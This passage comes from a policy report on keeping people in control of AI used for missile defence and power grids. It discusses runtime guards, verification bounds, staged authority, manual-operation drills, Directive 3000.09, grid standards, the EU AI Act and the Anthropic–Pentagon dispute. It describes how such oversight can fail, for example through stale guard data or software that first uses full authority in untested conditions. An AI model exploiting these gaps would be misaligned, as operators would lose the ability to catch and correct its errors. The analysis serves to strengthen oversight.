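### Guards, checks and mathematical bounds

That distance rule is a simple form of runtime guard, a checked mechanism that blocks or replaces an AI system's action when it would break a safety limit. In the earlier example of a city with two power lines, a model trained without data on line A being out of service set the distant power station's output to 270 MW, although line B could carry only 180 MW. A guard would calculate the load on line B, reduce the distant station's output to 180 MW and have the city's own station supply the remaining 120 MW of demand. Engineers can examine all of the guard's few rules, even if they cannot examine the model as completely.

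The guard would fail if its data still showed line A in service. In 2003, the software meant to monitor the Ohio grid still showed other lines in service after they had gone out. The guard also needs a working fallback. If the city's station could produce only 50 MW, the guard would have to disconnect customers using 70 MW.

Leaving switches alone is often a safe fallback on a power grid. Missile defence has no equivalent, because blocking a launch could save an airliner or let a warhead through. Guards in missile defence are more useful for enforcing limits that do not depend on identifying the target, such as a maximum number of shots.

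Software can also run a power-flow check before a switching action. Dividing a busbar takes several operations, and after each one the check has to cover the grid both as it stands and with any one major component lost. With five operations and 2,000 components, that is about 10,000 calculations. At a twentieth of a second each, they would take about eight minutes on one processor, so an operator in a hurry would need many processors. The check doesn't cover brief voltage swings and oscillations, which would need a separate simulation.

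Formal verification can put a mathematical limit on a neural network's worst error. The simplest method passes a whole range of inputs through the network at once. If an input lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and a neuron doubles it, the result must lie between 1.8 and 2.2. Repeating this for each layer gives limits on the network's output that hold for every input in the range.

These limits can be far too wide. Suppose two neurons each copy the same input and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but the method gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2 because it treats the copies as unrelated. More exact methods account for which neurons are active, but in the worst case each extra neuron doubles the number of combinations to check.

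Recent results on power grids are mixed. In Giraud and colleagues' 2025 experiments, a training penalty for the worst violations of generator limits did not protect the power lines. *A hard-constrained NN learning framework* (2026) still needed an optimisation step after the network's prediction to make the result strictly feasible. A bound also applies only to the inputs it covers, so one that holds for demand between 60 and 100 per cent of its nominal level guarantees nothing at 105 per cent.

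Engineers could prove that small changes to a radar image never change a missile classifier's label. That would help against noise, but an enemy can build a decoy that looks very different from the images the proof covers. A proof that the classifier identifies every warhead correctly would need a formula that defines a warhead, and nobody has one, which is the specification problem Parnas described.

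### Independent sensors, staged authority and manual operation

Independent sensors can catch mistakes that neither a guard nor a proof would detect. If two sensors each give a false alarm in one case in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will give one in only one case in a million. If one in ten of each sensor's false alarms has a cause that fools both, such as a cloud of debris, the joint rate rises to about one in 10,000, or 100 times higher. Requiring both sensors to agree also increases the number of missed missiles. If each independently detects 95 per cent of real missiles, both detect only about 90 per cent.

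Giving a tool authority in stages limits the harm from mistakes that testing has missed. A grid company could start with replays of past events, continue with advisory trials, and then let the tool make reversible changes at one substation before extending its control. Before each stage, managers should decide which results would justify giving the tool more authority and which would justify taking it away. The weakness is that a tool may gain authority by performing well in ordinary weather and then use it in its first severe storm.

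Golden Dome could have an extreme form of this problem. Guetlein expects operators to choose more automation as an attack speeds up, so the software might first use its full authority in conditions that nobody has been able to test. Exercises can rehearse the switch to more automation, but they depend on the same simulated threats as the other tests.

The final safeguard is manual operation, which people have to practise. A grid company could switch its AI off without warning for an hour on an ordinary day and check whether the operators keep every line within its limits. The drill should also remove any displays and forecasts that depend on the AI, because operators may not realise how much they rely on them. A second copy of the same software is no substitute for manual operation because it can fail in the same way, as FirstEnergy's backup server did in 2003.

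Missile crews can practise in the same way, but manual operation may be too slow for a large attack and impossible in the boost phase. For those cases, the fallback has to be simpler automation that has fewer tasks and a limited number of shots, and that engineers have tested separately. It will probably intercept fewer missiles than the AI would when working properly, so commanders need to decide in advance what evidence of a fault would justify switching to it.

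## Who is required to keep a human in charge?

Neither American weapons policy nor the rules for power grids require a person to approve every action that software takes. The Pentagon asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and North American grid companies must staff their control rooms with certified operators. The European Union's AI Act describes oversight duties in more detail, but it excludes the military and its oversight duties do not apply to electricity until December 2027. The Pentagon's policy and the North American standards cover fixed-rule software as well as machine learning. The AI Act is aimed mainly at machine learning, and the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic concerns general-purpose models.

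### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. It dates from 2012, and the latest public version appears to be the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive permits such weapons if their design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define "appropriate".

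The Pentagon has described this policy as stricter than it is. In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, it cited the directive to support its claim that "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, and a commander can exercise judgement earlier, when deciding where and when to switch a weapon on. Allied policies are similarly flexible. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

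The directive also requires a weapon to finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for more input. The relevant staff must be able to audit and explain its technology and data sources, which could be difficult for a learned classifier. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it.

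Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this senior review. They engage only targets that an operator has selected. These can be a specific group, such as one flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general class. A missile defence may therefore count as semi-autonomous if a crew approves an attack on 40 missiles it is already tracking. It is autonomous if officials approve a rule in advance to fire at any intercontinental missile, even if one considers that rule a form of human control. A weapon with both modes also counts as autonomous, so Golden Dome would not avoid the review by starting its adjustable setting at "none".

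### Why defences get lighter treatment

The directive exempts some supervised defences against "time-critical or saturation attacks" from senior review. These defences must still go through testing and legal review, and must let their operators exercise judgement.

The exemption makes sense for a ship or a base under attack. The crew has little time, the intended target is a machine, and the weapon protects a small area. Militaries also have decades of experience with such defences, including Patriot, Aegis and the Phalanx warship gun. But these weapons can hit people by mistake, as when Patriot shot down two crewed jets in 2003.

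The exemption fits interceptors in orbit much less well:

| Condition for the exemption | Space-based interceptors in automatic mode |
|---|---|
| The target is equipment, not people | Usually, but a rocket mistaken for a missile could carry astronauts |
| The attack is time-critical or a saturation attack | Yes |
| The weapon provides local defence of a staffed installation or crewed platform | Doubtful, since it would defend a whole country |
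| Operators can stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs | Only if they can disable an interceptor during its 45 to 75 seconds of flight |

The more natural reading of the directive is that these interceptors need senior review before development and again before fielding. The directive allows "networked defense", in which the weapon is not at the installation it protects, so officials could argue that a satellite protecting an Alaskan base qualifies. But "local" would mean very little if it covered an interceptor that hits a rocket near China to protect the entire United States.

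The reason for leniency is also weaker in orbit. A ship's defences engage objects near the ship, but a space-based interceptor could destroy a peaceful satellite launch close to a rival's territory. Senior review may not be due yet, because Golden Dome's interceptors are still prototypes and formal development normally begins after a preliminary design review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

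### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised directive appears to have become public by early December. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks of revising the directive quickly, particularly if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgement.

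Researchers also disagree about what the revision should cover. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain of software that leads to an attack as a weapon system. This would matter for Golden Dome, whose command software connects weapons that other programmes own. An error in combining sensor data could cause a wrongful launch even if every interceptor had passed its own review. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing terms instead, because people often confuse "semi-autonomous" with "operator-supervised". Clearer terms would help, but they might not bring the connecting software under review.

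Congress may turn parts of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The bill would require ways for operators to intervene, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository of failures and near misses. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, would check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

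These rules were not yet law in early December. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. The House released its own version the same day, and differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

An earlier defence act included a policy on autonomous weapons waivers, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. A bill in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, would require the defence secretary to notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days and explain the reasons for it.

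The rules also depend on staff to apply them. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises a GAO review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, though the sample is small and some projects were at an early stage. The office that teaches staff about responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts. The guidelines are a memo rather than a binding instruction.

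### A firmer line on nuclear weapons

Governments have been more definite about nuclear launches. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement that did not define control or provide a way to check compliance. The US defence act for 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The Senate committee's bill would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but not its use in choosing nuclear targets.

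In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed Resolution 79/239, which deals with military AI in general. A year later it passed a resolution urging nuclear-armed states to keep human control of nuclear command systems that use AI, though the United States and Russia voted against it. Neither resolution is binding.

A commitment to human control of nuclear launches does not cover conventional interceptors or guarantee that leaders receive accurate warnings. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, people kept control of nuclear weapons, and the danger came from false warnings on their screens. If an AI system falsely reported an attack, the American and Chinese commitment would still be met as long as a person decided how to respond.

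### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused, and in early 2026 it designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can exclude a supplier from defence work. The dispute was about those two uses, not military use in general. ARI cites press reports that American forces used Claude, through the Maven targeting system, in the war with Iran.

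Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might eventually be needed. The Pentagon held that the military should be free to use the technology for any lawful purpose, and that responsibility rested on "the human operator and the chain of command". It also worried that a supplier could interfere with a system during an operation.

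The June memorandum turned that worry into policy. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), interprets this as an order to drop companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is less direct, since a contractual limit on use does not necessarily give a company the technical means to disable a system.

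The two sides also discussed missile defence but disagree about what was said. The Washington Post reported in early 2026 that a Pentagon official had asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. According to a defence official, Amodei answered that the military could call the company and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had agreed to allow Claude's use in missile defence. A phone call would not work when someone has less than a minute to decide. If Anthropic's account is right, though, even a company with strict conditions made an exception for missile defence, much as the directive does.

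Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. In August a federal court in California found one supply-chain risk designation unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The rulings concern the government's power to exclude a supplier and do not settle how much human control a weapon needs.

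The government has a strong argument about interference, because nobody should depend on a missile defence that a company can switch off. The government could reduce this risk by running a fixed copy of a model on its own computers. Anthropic's argument about reliability is also strong, because learned models can fail in unfamiliar conditions. But a supplier's conditions are a weak safeguard, because the military can buy from a competitor instead. Legislation would apply to every supplier, and a future defence secretary could not simply rewrite it.

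### What grid operators have to do

North American grid companies have to follow reliability standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves in the United States. In 2024 there were more than 100 standards and over 1,800 registered organisations, according to NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*.

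The PER-003 standard requires certified operators in the control-room positions that run the high-voltage grid in real time. TOP-001 requires an assessment of the grid at least every 30 minutes, and TOP-010 requires a monitor that notifies operators if their alarm software fails. FirstEnergy had no such monitor in 2003. The three standards are based on the assumption that people are in charge, but they do not appear to forbid a company from letting software operate switches while a certified operator watches.

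In the same comments, sent to the Energy Department in April 2024, NERC was optimistic about AI. It suggested that AI tools could let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones, and that AI could adjust the settings of protection relays. Both ideas have risks. If Bainbridge is right, less experienced operators would struggle when the tool failed, and engineers can predict what relays will do largely because their settings stay fixed. NERC described its views as preliminary. Its list of possible uses drew partly on an online slide presentation and AI-generated information, so it is weak evidence that these uses would be safe.

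The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. People overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on its output), override its output and stop it. Grid companies must give this job to people with the necessary training and authority. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

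The AI Act's category of safety components may leave out important tools. An AI system that disconnects equipment to prevent damage seems to qualify, but one that recommends switching to reduce congestion costs may not, even though bad advice from it could also overload a line. The Act does not cover purely fixed-rule automation, such as an ordinary relay, whereas New York's reporting order uses a definition broad enough to include conventional optimisation programs. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a European missile defence system.

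In December 2025, cyber agencies from the United States, Australia and five other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that controls physical processes, including those on power grids. The guidance recommends human oversight and a way to keep operating if the AI fails, and advises against letting language models make safety decisions. It is voluntary, so utilities can ignore it unless a regulator or contract makes it binding.

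### Before and after an accident

| | US missile defence | North American grid | AI safety components in EU grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | Senior officials review autonomous weapons unless an exemption or waiver applies | No general approval of individual AI tools | The supplier assesses its own system, from December 2027 |
| Incident reporting | Mostly internal; the Senate bill would add a repository | Companies must report major disturbances, usually within about a day | Suppliers must report serious disruptions within two days of learning of them |
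| Investigation | Usually the military itself, sometimes GAO | NERC, FERC or a government inquiry | National authorities and expert panels |
| Liability | US law blocks most lawsuits over combat | Regulators can fine companies that break the standards | Fines, and claims under product liability law |

Defence has a stricter approval process than grids on paper, but grid failures get more outside scrutiny. The US Navy led the investigations after it fired on an airliner in 1988 and on its own jets in 2024. GAO's report on Dhahran shows that outsiders can investigate a weapon, but Congress has to ask them to. Grid investigations are not always fully independent either. ENTSO-E, an association of grid operators, set up the expert panel on the Iberian blackout.

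The difference in liability is larger. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the government and companies that had helped build Aegis. A federal appeals court ruled that the case could not proceed because American law protects the government from claims over combat. It applied the same reasoning to the companies. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability. A company that makes a faulty classifier might therefore lose future contracts but never have to compensate the people its product harmed.

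Reliability standards for grid companies were voluntary at the time of the 2003 blackout, but a 2005 law made them enforceable, and fines can now exceed $1 million a day for each violation. Customers who lose power may still struggle to recover their losses, because many American utilities have limited liability for outages.

Incident reports could improve both systems if they reached the people who need them. The test results on Patriot's misclassifications did not reach those people before 2003. The Senate's proposed repository would have helped only if someone had used it to change training and software. In missile defence, some details would have to stay secret, since a public list of decoys that had fooled the software would help an attacker.

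### Should AI need a certificate before the Pentagon buys it?

ARI proposes that suppliers demonstrate robustness, explainability and human oversight before they win a contract. It also wants a person to have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. ARI bases this figure on research suggesting that people need at least three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation. The five-second rule would exclude time-critical defences, probably including most missile defence, so the pre-contract certification is the more relevant part of the proposal here.

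ARI's account of the second friendly-fire shootdown in 2003 shows the kind of problem that testing for a certificate might reveal. After the first shootdown, the Army had put Patriot's launchers on standby so that a person would have to act before they fired. A tactical director later ordered them back to ready status, intending only to prepare, but the system engaged automatically. A realistic trial with ordinary crews could have revealed this danger even if a test of the software's accuracy had missed it.

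The main objection is delay. Hegseth argued in January 2026 that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". His department is also trying to speed up defences against drones. A spokesperson for the military's counter-drone task force rejected "slow-moving bureaucracy" as an answer to a threat that changes so quickly (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*).

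A simple model shows when delay is worth accepting. Let d be the delay in years, T the number of years the defence would be in service, and q the chance that certification finds a flaw that would otherwise make the defence useless for all that time. If an attack is equally likely in every year, certification prevents more harm than it causes when:

q × T > d

For a defence with a ten-year life, a three-month delay is worthwhile if q is above 2.5 per cent. For a drone defence that will be obsolete in a year, q would have to exceed 25 per cent. In a war, soldiers might discover the flaw quickly, which makes certification less valuable. The model leaves out mistaken launches, which are a reason to wait longer, and assumes the military has no other defence in the meantime.

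By this reasoning, the objection is strong for drone defences in wartime but weak for Golden Dome, whose more advanced stage is not due until 2035. New software for telling warheads from decoys could easily have more than a 2.5 per cent chance of a serious flaw. Engineers could also do much of the certification work during the interceptor competition, so it might add little delay.

Certification can also delay software fixes. Patriot's corrected software reached Dhahran a day too late in 1991, and it would have arrived even later if every fix had needed a new certificate. Urgent fixes need a faster process, with tests limited to what the change could affect and a full review afterwards.

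The main test probably shouldn't take place when the contract is awarded, because the supplier may not have finished the product and the training data may not match the product's eventual use. According to ARI, Maven's image recognition originally relied on data from the Middle East and was not useful in Ukraine until its developers added satellite images from there. A certificate issued at the start would not have covered use in Ukraine.

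It is also unclear who would do the certifying. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that some agencies struggled to find technical experts to evaluate contractors' proposals. Without more staff, a certification rule could lead to long queues or superficial checks.

In a better version, the Pentagon could require suppliers to disclose their training data and known failures, and to guarantee access for independent testers, before it awards a contract. The software would then undergo the full test before it is fielded, and again before the military gives it more authority or uses it in substantially different conditions. The directive already requires a new senior review when an autonomous weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially, so Congress could build on that rule and end the exemption for interceptors in orbit.
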